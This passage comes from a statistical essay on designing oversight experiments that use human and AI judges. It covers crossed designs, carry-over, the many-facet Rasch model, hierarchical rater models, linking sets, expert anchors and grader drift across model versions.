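The alternative is a *crossed* design, in which each judge works under both protocols. A judge who is 60 points too strict under both lowers both averages equally, so the difference between them is unaffected. The severity term becomes 2σ²(aj)/n, where *n* is now the total number of judges and σ²(aj) measures how differently the protocols affect different judges.

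Having every judge use both protocols helps more when more of a judge's severity stays the same under both. Suppose three quarters of the severity variance of 4,048 is stable and the remaining 1,012 changes with the protocol. With ten judges, the standard error from severity in the difference between protocols is then √(2 × 1,012/10), or about 14 points. It is 40 points in a nested design, where five of the ten judges use each protocol, and that design would need eighty judges to match the 14. The three-quarters figure is an assumption, and the stable share might be much smaller if a protocol changes how people read.

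Human judges can't grade the same report twice as if they had never seen it, so the experimenter can instead split the reports into two sets. Half of the judges read the first set unaided and the second with the critique, and the other half do the reverse. Any difference in quality between the sets then cancels out.

The order of conditions needs to be balanced too, because judges get tired and their standards drift, as Schipper's did over a single evening. If every judge starts unaided, the effect of the critique can't be separated from the effect of being in the second half. Suppose grades shift by π in the second half and the critique's true effect is τ. The aided grades minus the unaided grades will then be τ + π for judges who get the critique second and τ − π for those who get it first, and the average of the two groups is τ. Balancing both the order and the sets takes four groups of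 judges.

Balancing doesn't remove *carry-over*, the lasting effect of one protocol on work done under the next. Someone who has read several AI critiques may have learned to check whether a cited trial supports the claim, and will keep checking when reading unaided. If the carry-over from the critique to unaided reading is λ, and there is none in the other direction, the average of the two groups is τ − λ/2. For example, if the critique lowers grades by 60 points and half of that effect persists, the estimated reduction will be only 45 points.

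Carry-over is also hard to detect. The natural check compares the two orders using only each judge's first half, where nothing can have carried over. This is the nested design again, so the standard error is 40 points. A rest between the halves may remove fatigue, but judges will still remember what they have learned.

For a protocol that judges learn from, I expect a one-way design to be safer. All the judges begin unaided, then half receive the critique and half continue without it, and the experimenter compares the changes in their grades. Each judge's stable severity cancels, the unaided group controls for fatigue and practice, and nobody returns to unaided reading after seeing a critique. Under the assumptions above, ten judges give a standard error of about 20 points from severity, which is slightly worse than the fully crossed design and half that of the nested one.

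AI judges make crossing much easier, because a model that starts each grading with an empty context can grade the same report under both protocols without carrying anything over. Order can still matter inside a single prompt. In Anand's pairwise comparisons, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when the same answer came second. The shift varied between systems and reached 25 points for one. The obvious remedy is to show each pair in both orders. The 8.6 points can't be used to estimate a human order effect, because position in a prompt differs from the order in which a person tries two protocols.

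### Judge choice, prompt wording and repetition

An AI judge's protocol includes the wording of its instructions. In Messing's analysis of safety verdicts, the choice of judge mattered far more than the wording on its own, but the interaction between the three judges and the five versions of the instructions accounted for another 12.4% of the error variance in the overall score. Rewording the instructions hardly changed the average across the three judges, but it shifted individual judges in different directions. An experimenter who tried two wordings on a single judge could easily find a "protocol effect" that another model would not show.

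Repetition, like wording on its own, contributed less than 0.5%. Single verdicts varied a lot from one run to the next, but this noise averaged out over the 141 chatbot responses. Repeating a grading is therefore worthwhile when the grade of one report matters, but mostly wasteful when estimating an average over many reports. The components that involve the judge together contributed 73%. Leaving out any one of the three judges kept that total between 68% and 83%, so it wasn't due to a single unusual model.

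The small figure for wording holds only if every version of the prompt works. In a separate test on multiple-choice questions, the prompt components together accounted for 2.7% of the variance. Messing had excluded a version that produced many cut-off responses because it did not ask for a letter as the answer. Marking those responses as wrong would have raised the share to 70%.

Messing also shows that ignoring differences between judges can make an analyst's intervals too narrow. In simulations based on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between pairs of chatbot answers, intervals from one judge and one wording should have contained the full panel's average 95% of the time. They came reasonably close with 100 comparisons, but with 2,000 they contained it only 78% of the time, because more data narrowed the interval around that one judge's answer. Messing's model leaves out the system-by-judge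 interaction that sets Anand's ceiling, so the true uncertainty would be even larger where judges favour particular systems.

When a full crossing requires too many gradings, the experimenter can rotate the judges. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five models answer MT-Bench questions and then grade one another's answers and their own. They compared ways of allocating five judge calls per question, using the full panel's ranking as the reference. A single judge ranked a different model first in 51% of simulated runs. The figure fell to 27% when all five judges graded one answer, and to 20% when five fresh answers went to one judge each in rotation. An oversight experiment could rotate judges similarly, so that every judge grades the same number of reports under each protocol. Rotation cancels each judge's average offset, but it does not remove disagreements about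 particular works or any bias that the whole panel shares.

A rota cannot help an experiment that has only one judge. Brennan (2017), in *Using G Theory to Examine Confounded Effects*, calls this "the problem of one". If one AI model judges under the first protocol and another under the second, grading more works or repeating the same study will not separate the difference between protocols from the difference between models. Using one model for both protocols removes its severity from the comparison but still hides σ²(aj), so the result may hold only for that model. Brennan's remedy is a second study, which can be smaller than the main one, with at least two conditions of the missing facet. An experimenter could run the main comparison with one AI judge and have several others grade about two dozen of the reports under both protocols to find out whether the effect depends on the judge.

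## Estimating each judge's severity with the many-facet Rasch model

A variance component for severity shows how much judges differ in strictness, but correcting a grade requires knowing how strict its judge is. If every judge grades every work, the judges' averages are enough, because a stricter judge will have a lower average. When judges grade different works, though, a low average can also mean that the judge got poorer work.

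The many-facet Rasch model deals with this by estimating the works' quality and the judges' severity together. It extends a model of test questions that the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960. John Michael Linacre gave the first full account of the version that includes judges in 1989.

### How the model works

The model predicts how likely a judge is to give each grade. It does so through the logarithm of the odds of grade *k* against the grade just below it:

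log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − ρ − τₖ

- θ is the quality of the work.
- δ is the difficulty of the criterion. Accuracy might be harder to score well on than clarity.
- ρ is the severity of the judge.
- τₖ is the threshold for grade *k*, the point at which grades *k* and *k* − 1 are equally likely when δ and ρ are zero.

All four are measured in *logits*, the unit of log-odds. For any piece of work, a judge who is one logit more severe than another has 2.72 times lower odds of giving the higher of any two adjacent grades.

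Suppose a report has quality θ = 1, the criterion has difficulty δ = 0, and the 0-to-3 grading scale has thresholds −1, 0 and 1. For a judge with severity ρ = 0, the log-odds of the three steps up the scale are 1 − (−1) = 2, 1 − 0 = 1 and 1 − 1 = 0. If grade 0 has a weight of 1, multiplying by e², e¹ and e⁰ in turn gives grades 1, 2 and 3 weights of 7.39, 20.09 and 20.09. Dividing each weight by the total of 48.56 gives the probability of each grade. For a judge with severity ρ = 1, each log-odds value is lower by 1, so the weights become 1, 2.72, 2.72 and 1.

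| Grade | Probability with ρ = 0 | Probability with ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | .02 | .13 |
| 1 | .15 | .37 |
| 2 | .41 | .37 |
| 3 | .41 | .13 |
| Average grade | 2.22 | 1.50 |

The extra logit of severity lowers this report's expected grade by 0.72. A much better report, with θ = 3, would lose only 0.20 (2.67 instead of 2.87), because even the severe judge would usually give it a 3. Adding a fixed number of points to a severe judge's grades will therefore overcorrect near the top of the scale. The model avoids this by correcting in logits.

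### Estimation and the adjusted score

Programs such as Linacre's Facets estimate quality and severity, which nobody can observe directly, by starting from rough values and adjusting them repeatedly until the model's expected total for each work, criterion and judge matches the total of the actual grades. Judges don't all have to grade every work, as long as they have enough works in common to connect them.

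The analyst also has to choose a zero point. Adding one logit to every judge's severity and to every work's quality changes none of the probabilities, so the grades alone can't determine it. Analysts usually set the panel's average severity to zero. A judge with ρ = 0 is then average for the panel, which may be lenient as a whole. An analyst who has expert reference grades can set the experts' severity to zero instead.

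From these estimates, the analyst can calculate the grade a work would get on average from a judge of zero severity. This is its *severity-adjusted score*, or "fair average". Suppose the severe judge in the example gives a report grades averaging 1.50. If the analyst has already estimated from other reports that this judge has ρ = 1, the report's estimated quality will be θ = 1 and its adjusted score will be 2.22.

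The Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), written by Thomas Eckes, applies the model to an examination in German as a foreign language. Eighteen trained specialists graded essays by 307 candidates on three criteria, using four levels numbered 2 to 5. Two of them, Raters 10 and 14, gave almost the same average grade, 3.48 and 3.45, but Rater 10 had weaker essays to grade. After adjusting for this, the model estimated that Rater 14 was almost three logits more severe, and that an average essay would get 3.94 from Rater 10 and 3.15 from Rater 14.

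The harshest and most lenient specialists differed by 4.64 logits, or 1.23 points on the four-level scale. One candidate's grades averaged 4.33, but adjusting for severity raised the score to 4.84, enough to move the candidate to the top level. Many pairs of specialists agreed poorly, which was a warning sign, but good agreement did not guarantee fair grades. The two specialists whose grades correlated most closely (.84) were also the two harshest on the panel.

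In other panels the adjustment changes little overall. Linacre, Wright and Lunz (1990) analysed an exam for technicians who prepare tissue samples for the microscope, in which 15 judges graded 287 candidates. The judges differed by more than chance would explain, but all of them fell within 0.86 logits of one another. The adjusted measures ranked the candidates almost exactly as the raw totals did, with a rank correlation of .976. The judges still made a difference for a few candidates. The model placed one candidate with 25 points out of 45 level with another who had 33, because the first had more severe judges, yet a pass mark of 30 on the raw totals would have failed the first and passed the second.

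### Checking that judges are consistent

Correcting for severity makes sense only if a judge is about equally severe throughout. *Fit statistics* test this by comparing each grade *x* with the grade *e* that the model expects, relative to the variance *w* that it predicts:

z = (x − e) / √w

*Outfit* is the average of z² over all of a judge's grades. *Infit* is a weighted average, Σwz² / Σw. It gives less weight to very good and very bad works, where *w* is small and a minor difference from the expected grade can produce a large *z*. Both statistics should be close to 1.

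For the report with θ = 1 and the judge with ρ = 0, *e* is 2.22 and *w* is 0.60. A grade of 2 gives a z² of 0.08, while a grade of 0 gives 8.2. One 0 among ten grades would add 0.8 to the judge's outfit.

A value well above 1 indicates an erratic judge. A value well below 1 means that the grades are more predictable than they should be, which can happen if a judge sticks to the middle of the scale, grades every criterion on one overall impression, or confers with a colleague. Linacre suggests accepting values from 0.5 to 1.5, and other researchers prefer 0.7 to 1.3. All 18 German specialists were within Linacre's limits, so each was self-consistent even though their standards differed widely.

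In an oversight experiment, a judge can get a poor fit statistic by catching a flaw that the other judges missed. The model estimates a report's quality from its grades, most of which come from non-specialists. If one pharmacologist on the panel notices a misreported trial and gives the report a 0, the model will treat that grade as a large error.

### Similar correlations, different severity

Sunkavalli fitted the model to the twelve AI judges of student essays, with the human scores as the zero point. On the Portuguese essays, scored from 0 to 1,000, a Llama model graded 30 points above the human scores on average and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded 189 points below them, a spread of 219 points. Eleven of the twelve judges were harsher than the humans. Yet every judge's correlation with the human scores was between .47 and .56, and the correlations for the two extreme judges were nearly the same,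 at .50 and .53.

Adding a constant to all of a judge's grades doesn't change their correlation with experts' grades, so the correlation can't be used to measure the judge's severity. An experimenter who chose an AI judge by this correlation could end up with either of these two models.

The human scores came from websites where pupils submit practice essays. The data don't identify the graders, so the zero point may be inaccurate. The 219-point spread doesn't depend on the zero point, since all the judges graded the same essays.

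The Rasch model fitted these data badly. Infit ranged from .11 to .78, so the grades were far more predictable than the model allows. Each judge had given all five competency scores in a single answer, and the scores tended to correlate. Sunkavalli used the model only descriptively and checked every conclusion about severity against plain averages, which are trustworthy here because the design was fully crossed.

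On the English essays, the harshest and most lenient judges differed by 15% to 33% of the score range, depending on the prompt, while the two trained humans differed by 1% at most. But the judges' severity order changed when their instructions changed. When Sunkavalli reworded the Portuguese rubric, the rank correlation between the old and new orders was .89, so about 3 of the 55 pairs of judges switched places. In English, the correlation was .56, or about 12 pairs. Asking for one overall score on the Portuguese essays instead of five also made some judges harsher and others more lenient. A severity estimate for an AI judge therefore applies only to a model with a particular prompt, and an experimenter who edits the prompt should estimate severity again.

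Sunkavalli also tested whether severity distorts the choice of judge. Sunkavalli ranked twelve judges by an index of agreement with human scores that, unlike a correlation, is partly sensitive to severity, then estimated each judge's severity on half of the essays, subtracted it from that judge's grades on the other half, and ranked the judges again. Sixteen of the 66 pairs of judges swapped places, but the largest swap was by .029, and chance alone could produce one of .107, so the study could not demonstrate any change in the ranking. But the test was not very sensitive, since the judges' agreement scores all fell between .18 and .38 and a swap would have had to span about half of that range to be detected.

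### Human and AI judges on one scale

Jiao, Song and Lee (2025), in *Comparing Human and AI Rater Effects Using the Many-Facet Rasch Model*, used the Chinese exam writing that Song and colleagues had analysed with generalizability theory. This time the raters were ten AI models, all now old, and the two humans. Each rater graded all 120 pieces.

For the overall grade, eight of the ten models were within 0.60 logits of one another in severity, and the two certified humans were 0.61 logits apart. Gemini 2.0 was by far the most severe judge, at 1.25 logits above the panel's average, followed by OpenAI's o1 at 0.50. Both humans were more lenient than average.

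On the raw scale of 0 to 6, the two human raters differed by about 0.4 points, or 7% of the range. That is at least seven times the relative gap between the trained raters of Sunkavalli's English essays. Each set of essays had only one pair of human raters, so neither study shows how much trained raters usually differ.

The two human judges had the lowest infit values for the overall grade, .58 and .60, while three of the AI models had values above 1.3. Jiao and colleagues suggest that the humans may have overused the middle of the scale. They may instead have been more consistent than the AI models. The Rasch model's expected ratings are based on the whole panel, and ten of the twelve judges were AI models, so a judge with less random error than those models would also have a low infit. The sample of 30 students is too small to tell which explanation is right.

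### A new ranking of summarization systems

In these studies of essays, every judge graded every work, so severity couldn't affect how the works ranked. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, analyzed a less complete set of grades that OpenAI researchers had collected. Fifteen trained people graded short summaries of news articles from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 sources, including language models, human writers and a baseline that copied the first three sentences of the article.

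T5, a conventionally trained model, had the highest raw average of the language models. After Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish modelled the raters, two models trained on human feedback moved ahead of both T5 and the human-written summaries. The researchers attribute the change to differences among the raters, some of whom were harsh or rarely used the ends of the scale. If they are right, a developer relying on the raw averages would have picked the wrong system.

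I'm not convinced that severity explains much of the reshuffle of systems. Most raters who took on an article graded all 19 summaries of it, so a harsh rater would have lowered every system's average by a similar amount. Part of the reshuffle also appeared in a Rasch-type model with no rater terms, which suggests that converting grades to logits was enough to move some systems.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish could not estimate a joint model of all 19 systems, so they fitted a separate one for each. Each fit has its own zero point, and these may not match. If one system happened to draw harsh raters and its fit treated their average as zero, the system's score would not be adjusted for their harshness. Many summaries also had only one rater, and there was no outside standard to show which ranking was correct. They present the reanalysis as a proof of concept, but it does show that the choice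 of model can change which system ranks first.

### When severity isn't constant

The basic model gives each judge a single severity, but judges can be strict on some criteria and lenient on others. Jiao and colleagues analyzed each criterion separately, and their results show how misleading a single number can be. In this table, zero is the panel's average severity for that criterion, and a positive number means a harsher judge.

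| Judge | Task completion | Delivery | Language use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human 1 | −0.51 | −0.35 | −0.63 |
| Human 2 | −0.36 | −0.63 | −0.74 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.09 | −0.35 | −0.29 |
| DeepSeek V3 | −0.30 | −0.06 | 0.54 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.38 | 1.03 | 1.06 |

DeepSeek V3 was lenient about whether students had completed the task and harsh about their language. Its severity with the three criteria combined was 0.05, which made it look like the most neutral judge on the panel, but correcting its grades by that amount would not have fixed either problem.

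The remedy is to add an *interaction term* η for each pair of judge and criterion:

log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − ρ − η − τₖ

A positive η means that the judge is harsher on that criterion than the judge's overall severity would predict. A similar term for each pairing of judge and AI system can show whether a judge model favours reports from its own family. If a judge has graded forty reports for accuracy, all forty grades help estimate one η. But a judge's reaction to one report usually rests on a single grade, so no statistical model can separate it from random error.

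AI judges can grade the same report repeatedly, which separates a judge's consistent reaction to that report from random variation in its grades. But repeated grading doesn't explain why a judge is unusually harsh or lenient on a report. The judge may be the only one that missed a botched experiment, or the only one that detected it. Someone who knows the subject still has to read the report to find out why the grades differ.

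### Several grades of one work

The standard model can also overstate how precisely the grades measure ability. Suppose an AI system with ability θ has written five reports, and twenty judges grade each one. The model treats the hundred grades as independent evidence about θ, but if the system was lucky with one report, all twenty grades of that report will be high. With enough judges, the model's uncertainty about θ would shrink almost to nothing, even though the system had written only five reports. Generalizability theory avoids this problem because the person-by-task component stays in the error however many judges there are.

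Patz, Junker and colleagues (2002), in *The Hierarchical Rater Model for Rated Test Items*, solve this by adding a layer. Each piece of work has an unobserved "ideal" grade ξ, which depends on the ability of whoever produced it. The judges' grades then scatter around ξ:

P(k | ξ) ∝ exp[−(k − ξ − φ)² / 2ψ²]

Here φ is the judge's bias, which is negative for a severe judge, and ψ is the judge's inconsistency. More judges can make the estimate of ξ more precise, but only more works can reduce the remaining uncertainty about ability. The ideal grade is a consensus that the model estimates from the judges' grades, so it will be wrong if they all make the same mistake.

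The model also measures each judge's inconsistency directly instead of inferring it from fit statistics. Patz and colleagues applied it to a mathematics exam in Florida, where Raters 13 and 16 both had fairly small biases (−0.07 and −0.25) but very different levels of inconsistency (ψ = 0.43 and 0.72). With those estimates, when the ideal grade is 2 on a scale of 0 to 4, Rater 13 gives a 2 about 87% of the time, while Rater 16 does so only 52% of the time.

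In a simulation of how much the extra layer matters, 500 examinees answered five questions and three judges graded each answer. For examinees in the middle half of the ability range, the standard model's 95% intervals were only about 60% as wide as the hierarchical model's. For the weakest and strongest examinees, the standard intervals missed the true ability. The comparison favours the hierarchical model because the simulated data came from it, but the underlying problem doesn't depend on the simulation.

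The problem doesn't arise when θ is the quality of one particular report. Twenty judges give a lot of evidence about that quality if they work independently.

### Judges with few grades

Severity estimates are less precise for judges who have graded fewer answers. In one part of the Florida study, Rater 23 graded 915 answers, and the 95% interval for that rater's bias ran from −0.13 to 0.01 of a grade. Rater 19 graded only 70, and the interval ran from −1.16 to −0.26. A person in an oversight experiment may grade only eight long reports, and adjusting their grades with a poorly estimated severity could make the grades less accurate.

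*Partial pooling* reduces the risk by combining a judge's own grades with what is known about similar judges. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) includes it in the UK AI Security Institute's framework for checking automated graders. The model assumes that human judges' severities are spread around one average and AI judges' severities around another. It estimates both averages and both spreads from the data, and pulls each judge's estimate towards the average for its group.

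In the simplest case, the pooled estimate keeps a fraction σ²/(σ² + s²) of the judge's apparent distance from the group average, where σ is the standard deviation of severity in the group and s is the standard error of the judge's own estimate. Suppose σ is 0.5 and two judges each appear to be one logit more severe than the group average. The pooled estimate is 0.96 logits for a judge who has graded a lot and has a standard error of 0.1, but 0.50 for a judge with a standard error of 0.5. Pooling is reasonable when judges are alike, but it will undercorrect an unusually severe judge who has graded very little. With only two or three judges in a group, σ is also hard to estimate from the data, so the result depends heavily on the analyst's prior assumptions.

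The framework also includes interactions between judge and AI system and between judge and question. In one simulated example, the standard agreement statistic was below zero, which suggests more disagreement than chance would produce. When Dubois and colleagues removed each grader's severity, agreement rose substantially, so most of the disagreement had come from different standards. All the paper's examples use simulated data, so they show how to carry out the analysis but aren't evidence of how real AI judges behave. The framework's formula differs from the Rasch model's because it uses the odds of a score at or below each grade, so its estimates aren't interchangeable with Rasch severities.

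### Consistent judges or interchangeable ones

Generalizability theory and the Rasch model lead to different ideas of a good panel. In generalizability theory, any difference between judges adds error to absolute decisions, so the ideal judges are interchangeable. The Rasch model allows a judge to be as harsh as they like if they are consistent. Eckes quotes the language-testing researcher Tim McNamara, who argued in 1996 that training should aim to make each judge self-consistent, and that examiners should accept stable differences between judges and correct for them statistically.

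Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)*, from the help pages of Linacre's software, describes the same divide. School examiners want their essay graders to behave like "scoring machines", and use generalizability theory to check that little variation remains. Most serious users of Facets were in medicine, where judges act more like independent experts and the pass or fail decision matters to the individual candidate. The experts in an oversight experiment are probably closer to the medical judges. Because they are scarce and busy, it may be easier to measure their severity than to train it away.

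However, Rasch corrections apply only to the judges who took part, so a new judge needs a new estimate. Rasch analysts also tend to treat grades that don't fit the model as distorted measures of quality rather than as evidence against the model. This is reasonable when a judge gives an odd mark because they were tired, but riskier when that judge was the only one who understood the report.

If an experiment uses different judges for each protocol, the model can show that the judges who had an AI critique are harsher than the others, but not whether the critique made them harsher.

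## Linking judges through shared and expert-graded works

The Rasch model requires judges to grade some of the same works, which is hard to arrange with long reports. If each report takes three hours to grade, a judge who gives a study two working days can grade about five.

Suppose judges 1 and 2 grade works A to E, and judges 3 and 4 grade works F to J. Now add one logit to the quality θ of F to J and one logit to the severity ρ of judges 3 and 4. In the model's formula the two changes cancel,

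(θ + 1) − (ρ + 1) = θ − ρ

so every predicted grade stays the same. The data fit equally well whether the second group had good works and harsh judges or poor works and lenient ones. The model can still compare judge 1 with judge 2, but it can't compare either of them with judge 3. Ten judges in each group would leave the same ambiguity. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish recommend three to five judges per work, but they warn that repeated grading isn't enough without overlap between the groups.

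Gaps like this are easy to miss in a large study. *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')* analyses 142,030 marks from a British clinical examination for physicians. The full data set was connected, and so were the three subsets of three sittings that the researchers tried. But they also tried two pairs of sittings, and one pair split into 19 groups with no link between them. Whether a design is connected depends on who grades what, so an experimenter can check the planned assignments before grading starts.

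### Ways to connect judges

Full crossing, in which every judge grades every essay, gives the most precise estimates but takes the most work. Winsteps' *Judging Plans and Experimental Designs* gives an example with 32 examinees, three essays each, and 12 judges. Full crossing requires 1,152 gradings, a thinner network requires 180, and a minimal plan with one judge per essay requires 96.

The minimal plan works because each examinee's three essays go to different judges, so the examinee links the judges. This assumes that each examinee is equally able on all three essays after the model adjusts for the essays' difficulty. For AI reports, the equivalent assumption is that a system is equally good at every task, but the large person-by-task components in the California science assessment suggest otherwise. It is safer to have judges grade some of the same reports.

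Judges can be linked in a chain, where judge 1 shares works with judge 2, judge 2 with judge 3, and so on, but errors add up along the chain. In Sunkavalli's Portuguese essay data, disagreement about particular essays and replication noise had a combined variance of 5,348. If neighbouring judges share two works, the estimated difference between their severities has a standard error of √(2 × 5,348/2), or 73 points out of 1,000. Six judges form five links, so the standard error for the first judge against the last is √5 times as large, or 164 points. The judges' severities had a standard deviation of only 64 points, so that comparison would be nearly useless.

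If all six judges grade the same four works instead, the standard error of the difference between any two judges is √(2 × 5,348/4), or 52 points. This design takes 24 gradings, compared with 20 for the chain.

When few works get more than one grade, simulations mostly support having all the judges grade a common linking set. DeMars, Shapovalov and Hathcoat (2023) found in *Many-Facet Rasch Designs* that this design gave the smallest standard errors. Giving every work two judges was more precise still. In that case, it was slightly better for each judge to share many works with two colleagues than to share one work with each of many colleagues. We would expect the reverse from the arithmetic on chains, but the differences were small.

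A handful of common works can connect a large panel of judges. Myford (2000), in *Strengthening the Ties That Bind*, had every judge in a scoring session for the Test of Spoken English grade six benchmark tapes in addition to their normal workload. Every smaller subset of the tapes she tried still put the judges on one scale. High-scoring tapes gave the most stable links and low-scoring tapes the least. Wind and Jones (2018), in *The Stabilizing Influences of Linking Set Size and Model–Data Fit*, found in simulations that using small linking sets had little effect on estimates of examinees but somewhat more on estimates of judges. This matters for oversight experiments, which mainly study the judges.

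If no overlap is possible, the experimenter can assign works to groups of judges at random and assume that the groups received equally good work on average. Winsteps' *Nested facet designs* explains how to build this assumption into the model by *group anchoring*, which sets the average quality of each group's works to the same value. Random assignment makes these averages equal only in the long run. With the variance between essays that Sunkavalli found, two random sets of five essays would typically differ in average quality by √(2 × 13,716/5), or 74 points. Assuming instead that two random pairs of judges are equally severe would typically be wrong by 64 points. Both errors are about as large as the differences in severity that the experimenter is trying to measure. With 50 works per group, the first error would shrink to 23 points.

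*Group Anchoring in Rater‐Mediated Assessments with Sparse Designs and Rater Effects* (2026) reports a similar pattern from simulations and from 13 judges' grades of 75 high-school musical performances. Group anchoring ranked the students about as well as a partly connected design did, especially in larger samples, but its estimates of the judges were less stable. Winsteps' *Subset connectedness* suggests instead having experts choose a standard examinee from each group. For reports, the experts would pick one from each group that they consider equal in quality to those picked from the other groups, so the judges would have nothing extra to read.

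### How much overlap is enough?

Linacre suggested that two tests should share at least five judges and five tasks, but he gave no basis for the figures. In *Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model*, Uto (2020) used simulations to test how much overlap is needed. Uto counted the overlap as sufficient if the estimates were about as accurate as they would be for two tests with the same distributions of ability, severity and difficulty.

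With 100 examinees, ten tasks and ten judges who graded everything, one shared judge and two shared tasks were enough to link the tests. When only two of the ten judges graded each answer, linking required at least six shared judges and tasks in total. With 1,000 examinees and 20 judges, that minimum rose to ten when four judges graded each answer and to twelve when two did. Uto found that linking required one or two more of each if about half of the shared judges and tasks changed slightly between the tests.

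These numbers don't carry over directly to long reports. In the simulation that needed six links, each judge graded about 200 answers, so the shared judges' severities were well estimated. A judge who has read five reports provides a much weaker link.

A connected design can also produce adjusted scores that are less accurate than the raw ones. *Investigating the accuracy of adjusting for examiner differences* (Yeates and McCray, 2024) simulated a practical exam for medical students at two schools. Each school's examiners saw only their own students, but most examiners also graded the same four videos for their station. The stricter school also had the better students, so the difference in strictness was not apparent from the raw scores. The table shows the results for an exam with 12 stations.

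| Difference in severity between schools | Change in average error after adjustment | Students whose scores became more accurate |
|---|---|---|
| None | +2% | 49% |
| 5% of the scale | −17% | 59% |
| 10% | −44% | 75% |
| 20% | −71% | 92% |

Each student met twelve examiners, so most of the individual differences in severity had already averaged out. With no difference between the schools, the adjustment had little left to correct and mainly added estimation error. With only two videos and half of the examiners taking part, it increased the average error by 22%.

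In *The Effects of Incomplete Rating Designs on Results from Many-Facets-Rasch Model Analyses*, McEwen (2018) similarly found that raw averages of essay scores were often closer than adjusted averages to the fully crossed results, particularly in the sparser designs. Yeates and McCray therefore suggest first using the videos to find out how far the sites differ, and considering adjusted scores only when the gap is roughly 10% to 20% of the scale. An earlier study using the same method found a gap in that range, 16.3%, between four British medical schools.

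### Correcting grades against expert anchors

Shared works put judges on a common scale, but the whole panel may still be too lenient. Correcting that requires anchor works graded by experts. M and S denote the mean and standard deviation of the anchor grades, with subscripts E for the experts and J for the judge. There are three common ways to convert the judge's grade *x* to the experts' scale.

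- *Mean offset* adds the average difference: x + (M_E − M_J).
- *Linear equating* also matches the spread: M_E + (S_E/S_J)(x − M_J).
- *Equipercentile equating* matches ranks. If *x* is higher than 70% of the judge's anchor grades, it becomes the grade that is higher than 70% of the experts' grades.

Suppose the experts give four anchors 3, 5, 6 and 8, and the judge gives them 6, 7, 7.5 and 8.5. The judge is 1.75 points too lenient on average, and its grades are half as spread out as the experts'. Subtracting the mean offset gives 4.25, 5.25, 5.75 and 6.75, while linear equating recovers the experts' grades exactly. If the judge gives a new report an 8, the offset produces 6.25 and linear equating produces 7. Equipercentile equating can also fit a curved relationship, but it has to estimate a whole distribution from the anchors.

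Sunkavalli tested all three on the Portuguese essays, using the human scores as the reference, by repeatedly drawing anchors at random, calculating the corrections and applying them to 400 other essays. The errors below are root-mean-square errors, averaged over the twelve AI judges.

| Correction | Anchors | Error (points out of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 191 |
| Mean offset | 10 | 167 |
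| Mean offset | 30 | 162 |
| Mean offset | 100 | 160 |
| Linear equating | 100 | 154 |
| Equipercentile | 100 | 178 |

Ten anchors gave most of the benefit of a mean offset, but most of the error remained even with a hundred, mainly because the judges ranked the essays differently from the human graders. The judges' correlations with the human scores averaged about .515, and the human scores had a standard deviation of about 180, so no straight-line correction can bring the error below 180 × √(1 − .515²), or about 154 points.

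That is exactly the figure reported for linear equating, which suggests that Sunkavalli actually used regression. Matching the spreads with the formula above would give an error of 180 × √(2 × (1 − .515)), or about 177. Equipercentile equating also matches the spreads, so its error of 178 is about what we would expect even with unlimited anchors. Sunkavalli blames overfitting, but the method itself seems enough to explain the error. Equating stretches a judge's mistakes along with the real differences between works. Regression avoids this by pulling grades towards the average, but that also makes good and bad works look more alike.

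Disagreements specific to each judge can explain only about a sixth of the remaining error, although Sunkavalli attributes the error to them. The judge-by-essay variance plus a third of the replication variance (each grade was an average of three) comes to 4,097, while the squared error after a mean offset is 160², or 25,600. Most of the rest is a difference between the AI panel as a whole and the human scores. The models may have made the same mistakes, or the human scores may have been wrong, and more anchors of the same kind wouldn't show which.

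The remaining error matters for pass-or-fail decisions. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays passed on the human scores but failed on those from Amazon's Nova Lite. Applying a mean offset estimated from 100 anchors cut that share to 10%, but wrongly passed essays rose from 1% to 16%, so about a quarter of the essays were still misclassified.

### Regrading anchors to detect drift

An offset stays correct only while the judge's standard stays the same. To check this, the experimenter can have the judge regrade the same anchors later and compare each new grade with the old one. If *d* is the average change over *m* anchors and *s* is the standard deviation of the changes, a paired t-test divides *d* by s/√m. The check doesn't need experts because the old grades are the reference.

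Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer AI models on the Portuguese essays. A positive number means the newer model was more lenient.

| Change of model | Shift in average grade (points) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

All five shifts were larger than chance would produce. Sonnet became more lenient and then much harsher, so the direction of one update doesn't predict the direction of the next. An experimenter who graded one set of reports with Sonnet 4.5 and a similar set with 4.6 would see scores drop by 133 points with no change in the work. Correcting each version against 100 anchors removed the false drop on average, though a single correction was typically off by about 7 points.

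In repeated draws, 20 anchors were enough to detect four of the shifts at least 86% of the time, while the 19-point shift needed about 100. The standard deviation of the changes ranged from 47 to 104 points, depending on the pair of models. Even at 47, the standard error with 20 anchors is 10.5 points, so a 19-point shift is less than two standard errors. With 100 anchors, the same shift is four standard errors.

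Agreement with the human scores changed clearly in four of the five cases. Sunkavalli had predicted instead that updates would change severity but not agreement, which would make them hard to notice. Still, tracking agreement was a less sensitive check, and it doesn't show whether the judge has become harsher or more lenient.

Long-term drift among trained human judges can be much smaller. Measurement Inc., a scoring company, reports that cumulative drift in a large school testing programme changed pupils' scores by less than one point on scales spanning 432 to 582 points.

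The choice of anchors can make judges appear to drift when they haven't. Suppose 80% of reports deserve to fail and 20% deserve to pass, and every judge gets each decision right 90% of the time. An experimenter picks 50 reports that passed and 50 that failed, and has them graded again to the same standard. Because most reports deserve to fail, nearly a third of the 50 passes were mistakes, while hardly any of the fails were. The regrading will produce about 39 passes instead of 50, and the judges will seem to have become harsher. If the experimenter instead picked 26 passes and 74 fails, matching the proportions in the original grading, the expected number of passes would stay at 26.

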